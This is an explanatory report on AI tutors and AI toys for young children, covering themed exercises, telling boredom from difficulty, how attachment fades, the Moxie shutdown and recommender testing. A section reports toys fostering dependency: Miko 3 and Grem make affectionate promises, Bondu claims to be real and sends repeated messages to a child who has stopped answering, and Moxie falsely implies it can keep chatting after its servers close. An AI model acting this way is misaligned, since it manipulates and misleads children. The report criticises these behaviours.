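The standard version assumes that a skill, once learned, stays learned. This is reasonable for counting over a few weeks, but it would be a poor assumption about a child's liking for trains.

### Whether liking a topic helps young children learn

Toddlers learn new words better when the words come from a category they like. In *The role of interest in young children's retention of words*, Ackermann, Förster and colleagues (2024) taught new names for objects to 88 German-speaking children aged 24 or 38 months. They judged interest from parents' reports and from how much the children's pupils widened at pictures, and tested the children immediately, five minutes later and a day later. Both age groups remembered the words, and a child's interest in a category affected how well she recognised and retained its words. An earlier experiment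 by some of the same researchers found a similar advantage in 39 two-year-olds tested soon after learning. For words that toddlers already knew, interest slightly affected how fast they recognised them but not how accurately.

If Madhavan and Mani are right that a child's pupils widen in response to a fleeting interest, an interest can be useful for teaching even if it lasts only as long as the lesson.

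*How do Autistic and Neurotypical Children's Interests Influence their Accuracy*, by Rothwell, Westermann and Hartley (2023), compared autistic and neurotypical children with similar vocabularies. The children learned new names for animals, which the researchers treated as highly interesting, and for objects, which they treated as neutral. Both groups worked out the meanings equally well, but after five minutes the autistic children remembered the animal names more accurately than the neurotypical children did. A theme may therefore help some children much more than others.

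Interest and word knowledge are also linked over a longer period, though more weakly. In Madhavan and Mani's model of toddlers' vocabulary, a parent's rating of interest about 1.3 points higher on the seven-point scale at 18 months went with knowing roughly 90% of a category's words at 24 months instead of 87%. The model did not account for how many of those words the child already knew at 18 months, so a toddler who already knew more animal words may simply have looked keener on animals. The same parents supplied both the ratings and the word counts. Madhavan and Mani leave open whether interest leads to knowledge or knowledge to interest.

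In all of these studies, the children were learning about the thing that interested them, as when a toddler who likes animals learns the name of an animal. Using train wagons to teach counting to a girl who likes trains is different, because she is interested in the wagons and the lesson is about number. Most of the evidence on that kind of teaching comes from much older pupils.

### Exercises set in older pupils' interests

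Walkington (2012), in *Context Personalization in Algebra*, followed 145 ninth-graders, aged about 14 or 15, who used a computer tutor in their algebra lessons. In one unit, a randomly assigned group got story problems matched to their interests, while the rest got the standard versions with the same mathematics. For a sports fan, a problem about building a house at $46.50 per square foot became one about football tickets at $46.50 each.

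The pupils with matched problems did 10% better at the hardest task, writing an algebraic expression. Among struggling pupils the difference was 22%. There was no significant difference on easier steps. The more important result for a passing interest is that some of this benefit lasted. Several units later, when everyone was back on standard problems, the pupils who had been given matched problems were still 6% better at writing expressions, and among struggling pupils the difference was 20%.

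In a later trial, Walkington and Bernacki varied how closely problems matched what pupils do. They randomly divided 106 algebra pupils, most of them 14 or older, into three groups. For a pupil who liked video games, a standard problem about two faulty light bulbs in every 300 became either a "surface" problem about two game shops in every 300 breaking the rules, or a "deep" one about two monsters in every 300 dropping a rare treasure.

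| Group | Right on first attempt | Right answers per minute | Interest rating (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard problems | 65% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Surface theme | 75% | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Deep theme | 70% | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Together, the two themed groups rated their problems as more interesting by half a standard deviation and were less likely to click through hints or guess rapidly. Their advantage of 0.41 standard deviations in first attempts fell just short of statistical significance. They had already worked through three other themed units, so the gains may not all come from this one.

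Deep themes worked better for some pupils than for others. Among pupils who already used ratios or rates in their hobbies, the deep group scored about 16 percentage points higher than the surface group, but among those who hardly used numbers in their hobbies, it scored about 16 points lower. These figures are uncertain because each group had only eight pupils at the top level of number use, but the same problem could easily arise with a four-year-old who loves trains and knows nothing about timetables. An exercise that relies on timetables would test her knowledge of railways as well as her counting.

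In *The Role of Situational Interest in Personalized Learning*, Bernacki and Walkington (2018) themed four mathematics units around the interests of 150 high-school pupils and found benefits for their classroom exam results and their interest in mathematics. If the same happened with young children, a passing interest in trains could lead to a more lasting interest in numbers.

Other trials found little or no benefit. Walkington and Bernacki review several in which researchers put pupils' names, favourite foods or pop stars into ordinary problems, and most of the recent ones had little effect on results. They also describe a large study of middle-school pupils in which problems matched to broad interests such as "sports and fitness" were associated with slightly worse performance. The evidence from younger children isn't stronger. Walkington noted in 2012 that earlier mathematics experiments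 had all been at elementary-school level, and that few clearly showed learning gains. In *The Effect of an Intervention Personalizing Mathematics* (2024), Walkington, Bernacki and colleagues still called the results mixed.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) combined 34 publications on teaching through interests and found a medium-to-large effect on how interested learners said they were. They had 46 estimates of how well learners retained the material, but only six, from 375 people, of whether learners could apply it to something new. In a meta-analysis by Major and colleagues of personalised learning with technology in low- and middle-income countries, programs that adjusted to the learner's level had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations, significantly more than those that only linked to interests or only personalised feedback and support. A company with limited time should therefore get its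 model of the child's skills right before it works on matching interests, because a dull exercise at the right level probably teaches more than a delightful one at the wrong level.

### Exercises written by language models

Until recently, somebody had to write each themed exercise by hand, which limited tutors to a few broad themes. A language model can write a counting exercise about washing machines in seconds. Most recent studies measure whether pupils like the generated exercises, and fewer measure what pupils learn from them.

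*EDUMATH* (2025), the study closest to young children in age, gave pupils in grades 3 to 5 (roughly ages 8 to 11) some word problems written by people and others written by a language model. The model's problems used topics that teachers had chosen to interest the pupils. The children did about equally well on both kinds and preferred the model's, usually because they liked the topic. Only 12 children took part at one of the two schools, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in performance.

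A 2025 study by Taşdelen and Bodemer had more positive results. A language model wrote problems for individual elementary-school pupils as they worked, and their motivation, interest and performance all improved, according to *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026). But MIT Media Lab's *Generative AI-Enabled Context Personalization for Vocabulary Learning* reports an online experiment with 272 people in which examples based on the learner's interests raised motivation without improving learning.

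One difficulty is that a theme has to fit the individual. In *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026), seven teachers used ChatGPT to rewrite problems for 521 seventh-graders, aged about 12 or 13. The teachers chose themes for a whole class, but pupils often wanted references specific to their own interests. The study collected ratings of interest, not test results, and had no comparison group.

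The trial with the multi-agent system had the same difficulty. Eight teachers used it to produce 212 problems, and four AI checkers reviewed each one for faulty mathematics, implausible details, hard wording and themes that pupils wouldn't relate to. Pupils then gave 422 sets of comments. In 83 they liked the topic, and in 160 they disliked it or said it had nothing to do with their lives. One wrote, "Meh, *Call of Duty* isn't really MY thing." Another objected to the whole idea, writing, "I don't want to like math, this feels awful."

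None of these studies involved preschoolers, so they can't show how well a lesson inside a story would work at that age. A story about a horse who must find fourteen apples might hold a four-year-old's attention better than a word problem, or the child might follow the story and ignore the counting.

### When the theme gets in the way

A theme can distract a child from the skill it is meant to teach. Psychologists call attractive but irrelevant extras "seductive details", and *Motivating Students by "Personalizing" Learning around Individual Interests* lists them among the possible drawbacks of this approach. A whistling engine beside a row of dots is a seductive detail because the child can enjoy the engine without ever looking at the dots. If she has to count the wagons to find out whether the whole train has arrived, her interest in the train gives her a reason to count.

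A language model can also drop the skill a problem is meant to teach when it changes the theme. In the trial with eight teachers, it turned a problem about circles into a general proportion problem without circles, and a teacher had to ask it to put them back. The rewriting also raised the problems' reading level from about fourth grade to nearly seventh grade on a standard formula. The researchers think this may be because the software told the model that the pupils were in seventh grade. If a tutor read problems aloud to a five-year-old, a similar rise would make a counting exercise test the child's listening instead of their counting.

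*A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (2026) had a model rewrite 600 problems for 20 topics. The most common faults were unrealistic details and themes that didn't match pupils' experience, and one round of checking and rewriting removed many of them. For young children, ordinary software can do much of this checking by rejecting any exercise in which the number, layout, correct answer or instruction length has changed.

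A tutor can also keep using a theme after the child has tired of it. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* notes that Khan Academy's AI tutor can remember pupils' interests, so its notes could become outdated, as a toy's can. No trial has measured how a stale theme affects learning. The comments from seventh-graders suggest that it would at least make the exercises less appealing, and a girl who is bored with trains might mistake that for boredom with counting.

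A tutor can handle changing interests by asking "What shall we count today?" at the start of every session and deleting the answer at the end. This simple approach is enough because a wrong theme harms a lesson much less than a wrong skill estimate. The tutor needs a stored interest only for a child who can't or won't answer, and it can offer that interest as one of three choices.

### Telling boredom from difficulty

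The most harmful mistake is to treat a child's loss of interest as a loss of skill. A child who can count to twenty gets bored and answers carelessly, so the tutor lowers its estimate of her ability and sends her back to counting to ten. Those exercises bore her more, and she makes even more mistakes.

The software in Walkington and Bernacki's trial estimates boredom from logged signals such as how long each action takes and how often a pupil asks for help. To detect rapid guessing, it also considers whether the pupil's earlier work suggests that she knows the skill. But researchers developed those detectors with teenagers doing algebra, and a four-year-old who takes ten seconds may be counting, daydreaming or talking to her brother. Because the theme is separate, the tutor can check more directly by changing the theme and the difficulty one at a time.

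| What is wrong | Same counting, new theme | Much easier counting, old theme |
|---|---|---|
| She is tired of trains | Mostly right | Still careless |
| The counting is too hard | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| She has had enough for today | Mostly wrong | Still careless |

In the last case, the tutor should stop and leave the skill estimate unchanged. If the counting seems too easy for her, it can try one harder exercise before stopping.

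The following invented example uses the knowledge-tracing numbers from earlier. The tutor starts with a 20% chance that a girl can count to twenty.

| Session | Theme | Right answers | Chance that she can count to twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trains | 1 of 3 | 17% |
| 2 | Trains | 2 of 3 | 44% |
| 3 | Trains | 2 of 3 | 73% |
| 4 | Trains, then horses | 0 of 2, then 2 of 2 | 92% |
| 5 | Horses | 1 of 3 | 82% |
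| 6 | Plain dots | 3 of 3 | 99% |

In session 4, she gets two train exercises wrong. Counted in full, those errors would cut the estimate from 73% to 23%. But she tapped each picture within a second, which is too fast to count fourteen wagons. The tutor therefore assumes that she is bored, and that a bored child who can count still gets only half her answers right. Each error then multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.75, or two thirds, instead of one third, and the estimate falls only to 55%. (If she was tapping completely at random, the errors reveal nothing and the tutor should ignore them.)

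The tutor then switches to horses, lined up along a fence, with the same numbers as before. It keeps the 55% estimate, which rises to 92% when she gets both exercises right. A child who couldn't count would guess both correctly only one time in sixteen. If she had taken her time over the horses and got both wrong, the estimate would have dropped to 12%, and the tutor would have been right to give her easier exercises.

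Her success with horses is evidence that she can count, but hardly any evidence that she now prefers horses, so the tutor asks her again in session 5. She picks horses, but this time she counts slowly, pointing at each one, and loses her place twice after fifteen. She shows no sign of boredom, so the tutor gives the errors full weight and adds practice with the numbers from sixteen to twenty.

Session 6 has no theme, like the later algebra unit in which Walkington's pupils went back to standard problems. If she could count horses but not dots, the tutor would have more teaching to do. She gets all three right, so the tutor can move on to adding.

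The percentages for slips, guesses and boredom are assumptions. A company would have to estimate them from many children's answers, separately for each age, because a three-year-old who can count will slip more often than a six-year-old. It would also need to test the check on children whose skills a teacher has assessed in person, since no published trial has done so at this age.

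## When a child's attachment fades or the product ends

Switching a tutor's lessons from trains to horses only helps if the girl comes back for the next session. One day she will lose interest in the product itself and stop coming back. Or the company may switch off its servers, and her toy will stop talking while she still loves it. If she loses interest, the product has to do little except let her stop using it. A shutdown takes preparation, and most of that must be done before anyone buys the toy.

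### How children outgrow a comfort object

Many toddlers have a blanket or soft toy that they want at bedtime or when upset. The paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott gave the classic account of these comfort objects in *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (1953). The child decides what happens to the object, and a parent can spoil it just by washing it. It loses its meaning over several years, usually without a moment of parting. "It is not forgotten and it is not mourned," Winnicott wrote. He drew on clinical work, not a survey, so he describes a common course but doesn't show how many children follow it.

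A child who is still attached to an object may not accept a replacement. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could copy objects exactly. The children were less likely to accept a copy of an object they were attached to than a copy of a favourite toy.

An AI toy is much easier for other people to change than an ordinary toy. A software update can alter its voice or manner overnight, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that people may experience a big enough update as the loss of the companion. The company can also end the conversations and leave the child with only the plush toy.

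Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, say that AI products differ from the stuffed animals children have loved for generations because they answer the child. They add that there is little data on what happens when children form relationships with AI. An AI toy can ask a child to come back, whereas the gradual fading Winnicott described depends on an object, such as a blanket, that never does.

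### How interest in a robot changes over weeks

Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, put a small humanoid robot in a classroom of toddlers for more than five months. The quality of the children's interaction with it improved steadily for 27 sessions, then fell quickly over the next 15, when the researchers made the robot behave predictably. It rose again in the last three sessions, when they restored the robot's full range of behaviour. By then the toddlers treated the robot more like another child than like a toy.

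A fall in use therefore doesn't always mean a child has outgrown something. These toddlers turned away from a robot that had become dull, and variety brought them back. Three sessions are too few to tell whether the recovery would have lasted, since the change itself may have attracted them.

Kanda, Sato and colleagues designed a robot, Robovie, to hold children's interest for longer, and describe testing it in *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School for Long-Term Human–Robot Interaction* (2007). Robovie called pupils by name, gradually showed new behaviours to those who spent more time with it, and confided personal matters to its most regular visitors. It kept some pupils interested for the whole two months. Robovie used all three methods together, so the trial can't show which of them worked.

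Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) tested the effect of a robot's memory more directly in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship*. Forty-six children aged 8 to 10 met a robot five times over two months. When the robot used what it remembered about them to link the sessions and suit their interests, the children stayed interested for longer and felt closer to it. The sessions were about two weeks apart on average, so much of what the robot remembered was still recent. A four-year-old's speech is harder to recognise and her interests change faster, so a toy's memories of her would more often be wrong.

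Families may keep a robot long after it has lost its original purpose. In *I don’t Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot. Eighteen still had the robot after the children had outgrown it, and many charged it, displayed it or gave it a new role in the household. Families may likewise keep a comfort object for years after the child stops needing it.

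Toys that run on language models are too new for studies of that length, and Xiao and colleagues note that research on how children use them remains limited. The early signs are less encouraging than those from the robot studies. Schlosser (2026) describes a University of Washington study in *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI-stuffed toys*, in which children quickly went from curiosity to frustration and then hostility. If a child drops a toy because it keeps misunderstanding her, there may be no attachment to fade, and the company should fix the toy before trying to win her back.

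### How toys respond to affection and leaving

The University of Cambridge's study of Gabbo shows how one toy handled affection. The university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes the year-long project, which Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson co-authored. They surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with early-years staff and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to encourage conversation. The project focused on areas of high disadvantage, and the researchers kept the group small to examine the play closely.

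Children hugged and kissed the toy, Gabbo, and told it they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre cautions that this may simply reflect their vivid imaginations. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo asked the child to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", Gabbo misheard, called itself "a happy little bot" and asked what to talk about next. The researchers think this response may have signalled that the child's sadness was unimportant.

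Gabbo was also poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it replied that it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. This could also matter when a child's friendship with a toy ends, because pretending is a natural way for a preschooler to say goodbye. She might tuck the toy into bed or send it on a long holiday, and a toy that can't accept an imaginary present would probably spoil that game too.

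The Cambridge researchers recommend that regulators limit how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, according to *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide*, from the Childhood Trust, the charity that supported the study. They also recommend that manufacturers test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release, and that companies supplying language models restrict which toy makers can use them. They advise parents to keep the toy in a shared room and join in the play. Most of the parents and educators thought AI toys could help children's communication skills, so the report recommends caution and regulation rather than rejecting the toys outright.

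The toys that Common Sense Media tested replied too warmly, unlike Gabbo, whose replies were too cold. When a tester said they looked forward to chatting with Miko 3, the robot replied that the chats "make me so happy". Asked whether it enjoyed talking as much as the tester did, it said, "Not as much as I like you." It also agreed to talk all night. When a tester raised a concern about overuse, Bondu insisted, "I'm real as your friend." Grem promised a tester who confided in it that it would always be available.

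When a tester using a six-year-old's account ignored Bondu, the toy sent several follow-up messages to restart the conversation. This was the closest any of the toys came to discouraging a child from leaving. Some of the toys cap free use at 30 hours a month, so a child who has grown attached may lose access if her parents can't or won't pay. The company then earns more if she finds it hard to stop. Common Sense Media found no safeguards in the toys against attachment or dependency.

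Researchers talked to these toys themselves, and some of their lines invited an affectionate reply. Their examples show what the toys can say, but not how often a child at home would hear it. Ignoring a toy is also different from saying goodbye to it. Software can't easily tell whether a silent child has left or is thinking, so one follow-up question would be reasonable, but several in a row are hard to defend.

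A better answer to "I love you" would fall between Gabbo's warning and Miko 3's declaration. The toy could say, "Thank you, that's a kind thing to say. Who else do you love?" This reply is friendly without claiming feelings, and it turns the conversation towards people who can love the child back.

### What happened when Moxie closed

Moxie was a small blue robot for children aged 5 to 10, with an animated face and a language model that ran on remote servers. Its maker, Embodied, released it in 2020 and sold it for $799. Tens of thousands of US families had one. In December 2024 the company announced it was shutting down. A lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

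Families learned about the closure by email. Embodied's *Closing FAQs* said that Moxie would probably stop working "within days", though the company couldn't give a date, and that no staff would be available to help afterwards. The notice came with a letter to help parents explain the closure in an age-appropriate way. Embodied offered no refunds or repairs. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* notes that Moxie had still been on sale, so some families may have had theirs for only a short time.

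Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye to their robots. "I don't want her to leave," one child wailed in a clip described in Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026). One parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated, and another hoped the company would give them a couple of days to say goodbye.

The robot itself gave misleading information about the shutdown. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* describes a video in which an owner asked whether to keep Moxie on a shelf afterward. Moxie said it liked the idea because "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together", which would be impossible once the servers were off. It then said that it loved her and asked for a special memory to share before they said goodbye. A child could easily have believed that the robot would still talk to her from the shelf.

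About a week and a half after the news broke, AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* described a plan for OpenMoxie, a program that would run on a home computer and replace Embodied's servers. In *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners that the program was ready and that the servers would close by 30 January. Owners had to install an update on the robot before then, which could take an hour, and set up the program themselves. Embodied referred them to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video for help. It gave no warranty and promised no further updates.

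A child whose parents expected the robot to stop working within days may have said a final goodbye, then found that it kept talking for weeks. After that, whether it kept working depended on how good her parents were with computers.

In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the company's public messages and owners' reactions online. They found no structured process for ending the relationship, which left parents to do the explaining and handle the emotional and technical work. They contrasted this with the care that companies put into a child's first days with a social robot, when the bond is forming.

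It is much less clear how most children reacted. Yang and colleagues searched three social media sites for videos of the shutdown and got 280 results, of which 11 were distinct videos directly about it. Families more readily post videos of a sobbing child than of one who isn't upset, and some distressed families will have posted nothing. The videos therefore show that the closure badly upset some children, but not how many or for how long.

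Yang and colleagues then showed four of the saddest clips to 72 US adults and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but also parents, developers, marketers and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue. Supporters suggested ways to pay for it, while opponents cited business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependency. One participant thought it "insane" that the robot's design "more or less" simulated death. Watching four minutes of crying children may have led participants to assign more blame than they otherwise would, so the survey is more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of public opinion.

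### Rules for letting a child go

A child who is losing interest in a toy needs nothing from it, and most of the rules for this case cover what the toy should not say or do. The example replies below are invented.

| Moment | Reply that lets her go | Reply that holds on to her |
|---|---|---|
| She says goodbye | "Bye!" | "Already? Just one more story?" |
| She walks off in the middle of a story | One question, then silence | "Hello? Are you there? I've got a surprise for you!" |
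| She says she likes her new scooter better | "Scooters are fun." | "I thought I was your best friend." |
| She comes back after three months | "Hello! What shall we play?" | "Where have you been? I missed you so much." |

*Accepting a goodbye at once* is partly a matter of speech recognition, because the software has to guess whether a mumbled word was "bye". The two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If the toy stops by mistake, the child can simply speak to it again, but if it misses a goodbye, it keeps talking to a child who is trying to leave. Suppose the designers judge the second mistake four times as bad. The toy should then stop whenever the probability *p* that she said goodbye satisfies

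4p > 1 − p

which means whenever *p* is above 20%. An off switch or a parent's "time for dinner" should stop it with no guessing at all.

*Sending no appeals to return* covers more than speech. A light that blinks for attention, a notification on the family tablet and a counter of days played in a row are also appeals to return. Resetting the counter to zero after a child spends a weekend at her grandmother's is a reproach, even if the toy never mentions it. The company can send any reminders to the parents, who can decide whether to give the toy another chance or donate it.

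An AI toy should not claim hurt feelings, especially with the youngest children, who, according to Common Sense Media, can't reliably tell an AI from a person. A four-year-old who hears that her toy was lonely may feel guilty about having played outside. The claim that the toy was lonely is also false, or at least nobody at the company has good reason to believe it. Pretend play is an exception. If she says the toy is sad because it lost its hat, the toy can play along, because she chose the feeling and can end the game when she likes.

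The rule about *greeting a returning child without reproach* also helps keep the toy from relying on outdated information about her. By the estimate used earlier for expiry dates, an interest that lasts about two months has only a 22% chance of surviving a three-month absence. A toy that greets her with "Let's get back to your horses!" may be bringing up an interest she has lost. Asking an open question instead has no downside, since by then the software should have deleted most of its notes about her anyway.

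### Whether some encouragement helps

There is a serious case against making it too easy for a child to leave a toy, because she might stop just before she starts to benefit. Children give up on plenty of things that are good for them, and parents and teachers are right to encourage them to try once more. Memory and warmth kept children interested in Ligthart and colleagues' robot. Longreads' account of companion robots for autistic children mentions research suggesting that the robots can help children practise social skills, which takes repetition.

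*A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning With a Peer-Like Robot Playmate in Preschool* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019) provides some of the best support for this view. Seventeen children aged 4 to 6 played a storytelling game with a robot in eight sessions over two months. They copied the robot's language more over time, and those who copied more of its phrases scored higher on a later vocabulary test. Children also copied the robot more when it matched its stories to their language ability. But the study was small, and the researchers observed the copying rather than assigning it, so the link to vocabulary may only mean that more able children were better at both. Still, it is plausible that a child learns more from a companion she feels at ease with.

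But all of these effects came from what the robot did while the child was playing. Ligthart and colleagues' robot picked up where the last session had stopped, Kory-Westlund and Breazeal's told stories at a suitable level, and the toddlers in Tanaka's classroom returned when the robot became interesting again. None of these benefits depended on the robot begging a child to stay or sulking when she left. The evidence supports a toy that remembers the story and has something new to offer, and designers can build one that still lets the child go at the first "bye".

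There seems to be no trial with young children that compares a toy that accepts a goodbye with one that asks for another five minutes. The second would probably hold children's attention for longer, but that wouldn't show that they were better off. Until somebody tests this, the toy should leave it to adults to persuade a child to continue. An AI tutor can encourage a child to try a harder word in the middle of an exercise, since the aim is for her to learn it. If she wants to stop for the day, the tutor should save her place. Her father can insist on ten minutes of reading practice because he knows whether she is tired and will be there to comfort her if she cries.

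The argument for continuity is much stronger when the company ends the product than when the child loses interest. A child who has practised conversation with a robot every day for a year may rely on it, and a sudden end takes away both the practice and the companion. Accepting a child's decision to stop is consistent with giving her time to adjust when the company ends the product, because both let her set the pace.

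### Planning the end before the first sale

Companies have ended support for robots that their owners were attached to. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* reports that Sony's decision to stop repairing its AIBO robot dogs led to mourning ceremonies in Japan. According to *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020), the home social robot Jibo told its owners that its servers would soon shut down and performed a last dance. More closures are likely. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) predicts that regulation will speed them up, and toy makers will soon be barred from selling new AI toys in two of the largest US states.

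A company that is running out of money can't pay to end a product well, so it has to set the money aside earlier. If servers cost $2 a month for each toy, keeping them running for a six-month notice period would cost $12 a toy, or 1.5% of Moxie's price. The money should sit in a separate account that creditors can't reach if the company fails. A richer company can also offer refunds. When Amazon discontinued its Astro robot in 2024, it refunded the $2,349.99 price and added a $300 credit, according to Popular Science.

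The toy should also keep some function after the company stops supporting it. Many of Yang and colleagues' participants suggested this, and in 2024 campaigners asked the US Federal Trade Commission to look into products that stop working when their software support ends. According to Popular Science, an offline mode would be hard or impossible for a robot like Moxie. That is probably too pessimistic, since Gupta and Hsu have already designed a companion's memory to run on small devices. A toy can also be worth keeping without a language model. If it could still play fifty recorded stories in the voice the child knows, the change would be less sudden, and she could outgrow the toy in her own time.

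The toy needs a script for its last conversations, because a language model that hasn't been told about the shutdown is likely to make something up, as Moxie's promise to chat from the shelf suggests. An honest script for a young child could be: "The company that helped me talk is closing. Soon I won't be able to talk any more. I'm a toy, so it doesn't hurt, and you can still play with me." If the child is told that the toy is going on a journey, she may wait for it to come back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* analyses online communities where people who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to undo it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. These people used adult-style companions such as Replika, and those who chose to leave may have been readier to go. It still seems wise to let the child choose the last story, and to avoid announcing a final goodbye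 until the date is certain.

The way the toy powers down matters too. In *It was Tragic* (2025), people who watched an industrial robot make a turn-off gesture saw it as something like death, even though the robot looked nothing like a person. The researchers questioned them right afterwards, so the feeling may have passed quickly. A toy with a face would probably have a stronger effect, but designers can easily avoid drooping eyes and a fading voice.

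According to *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a company that retires a personalised robot has a duty to support attached users and to delete or archive what the robot has learned about them. For young children, that support should go through their parents. The company should tell parents first and give them the closing date, a short explanation to read aloud, and a setting that controls whether the toy mentions the closure. Some children will already have forgotten the toy, and they don't need it to turn on and say goodbye.

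## Testing whether the system keeps up with the child

A toy with a sensible forgetting rate and an expiry date on every note can still be telling train stories a month after a child has moved on to horses. Its maker has to test for this, and the test engineers normally run on a recommender would probably miss it.

### The usual test and what it rewards

The usual test is offline, meaning it uses records of what people have already chosen and needs no children. Engineers hide part of each person's history, train the software on the rest, and score how well it predicts the hidden part, as described in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026). Most often they hide each person's last choice, a method called leave-one-out. In *Time to Split* (2025), Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues looked at 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 on recommenders that use the order of a person's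 choices, and found that 77.3% used some form of leave-one-out.

Suppose the girl plays 20 times and switches from trains to horses at session 11. Leave-one-out tests the software only on session 20, after it has had nine sessions of horses to learn from. The software could have offered trains in every session from 11 to 16 without lowering its score. Gusak and colleagues also object that people's last choices fall on different dates, so the software may train on events that happened after the choice it has to predict. The test they consider closest to real use trains the software on everything before a fixed date, then has it predict each later choice in turn from all of that person's earlier ones. If the date were set just after session 10, this test would score all ten sessions from the switch onward.

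Offline tests also favor software that repeats people's past choices, because repeat choices are easier to predict than new ones. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (Li, Jullien and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of predicting a shopper's next basket of groceries. On two of the three datasets, a rule that listed each shopper's most frequent purchases beat four of the five deep-learning methods.

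Repeating earlier items also scores well in conversation, which is closer to what a talking toy does. Kostric and Balog (2026) retested seven systems in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*. In the test conversations, one person recommends films to another, and the system has to predict which film that first person will name next. A rule that repeated the films already mentioned, latest first, scored 0.043 for its first guess, and the best trained systems scored 0.049. When the researchers stopped counting repeated films, the rule fell to zero and the best system to 0.026.

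Scoring repeats and new choices separately makes more sense than dropping repeats from the test, because many young children do want last night's story again. With separate scores, a toy can't make up for missing every new interest by getting the old ones right.

Engineers can also plant a change in the data and see how the software copes. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, took two years of five-star book reviews by 1,488 people and gave half of the second year's books new labels, so that the software would treat them as unfamiliar. They trained an old model on the first year and a new one on both years, then compared them:

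stability = 1 − (old model's score on year 1 − new model's score on year 1)

plasticity = new model's score on year 2 − old model's score on year 2

A method that copies the choices of similar readers scored 1.04 for stability and 0.18 for plasticity. A method that summarises each reader's taste in a few numbers scored 0.99 and 0.28, so it adapted better but retained slightly less. However, only the labels had changed, not the readers' tastes, so the test shows whether software can learn new items, which is easier than detecting that someone has stopped liking the old ones.

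### Simulated listeners and real ones

Children are hard to recruit, so researchers often simulate them. *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025) tested whether simulated listeners still resemble real ones over the years. It used records from the music service Last.fm for 1,262 people who were 12 to 25 years old in October 2011. Only 23 were 12, and 42 were 13.

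The first six months of listening trained a recommender. The researchers used the next six months to fit a model of how each person chooses, in which a genre's pull depends on how often and how recently the person has listened to it:

pull = sum of t^(−d) over past listens

Here *t* is the number of hours since a listen and *d* is a decay rate between 0.3 and 0.8, chosen separately for each person. With *d* at 0.5, a listen from 100 hours ago counts a tenth as much as one from an hour ago. Each simulated week, the recommender offered ten artists, the simulated listener picked from them, and the recommender retrained on the picks. The simulation covered the six months used for fitting and the following four years.

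The researchers then compared the genres of the artists that each real person and their simulated twin discovered, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the 13-year-olds, the score fell from 0.684 at the start to 0.578 after a year and 0.497 by age 17. Over those four years, alternative music fell from 17% to 13% of the real teenagers' new artists, while it went from 21% to about 22% of the simulated teenagers' new artists.

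Younger listeners moved further from their starting tastes than older ones did. But the match between real and simulated listening worsened by similar amounts at every age, so the assumption of stable preferences failed for young adults as well as children. The study counted each artist only once per person, so it can't show whether the teenagers kept replaying old favourites.

Anyone who tests a toy on simulated children, as Gupta and Hsu did, risks overrating software that is too slow to forget old preferences. A simulated child built from a few months of real behaviour will probably change too little to expose the problem.

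### Children as a small part of the data

Even with real records, an average over all users reflects children's results very little, because children supply so few of the records. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025) compared children with the "mainstream", the age group that supplies most of the data, which was 18 to 49 for films and books and 17 to 29 for music. The study trained recommenders on everybody's data and then on children's alone. The accuracy figures below are for one standard method and run from 0 to 1, depending on how near the top of the list it placed the hidden choices.

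| | Films | Books | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,040 | 35,029 | 44,349 |
| Ages that count as children | Under 18 | 12 to 17 | 12 to 16 |
| Children's share of users | 3.7% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| Accuracy for the mainstream | 0.322 | 0.080 | 0.030 |
| Accuracy for children | 0.292 | 0.106 | 0.038 |
| Accuracy for children, trained on children only | 0.197 | 0.034 | 0.033 |

Children got less accurate film recommendations than the mainstream, but more accurate music recommendations. The difference in accuracy for books was not statistically significant, though the genres of the recommended books suited children less well. Music recommendations were probably more accurate because children replayed popular songs, which recommenders tend to favour. Children played each song about five times a year on average, compared with about three for the mainstream.

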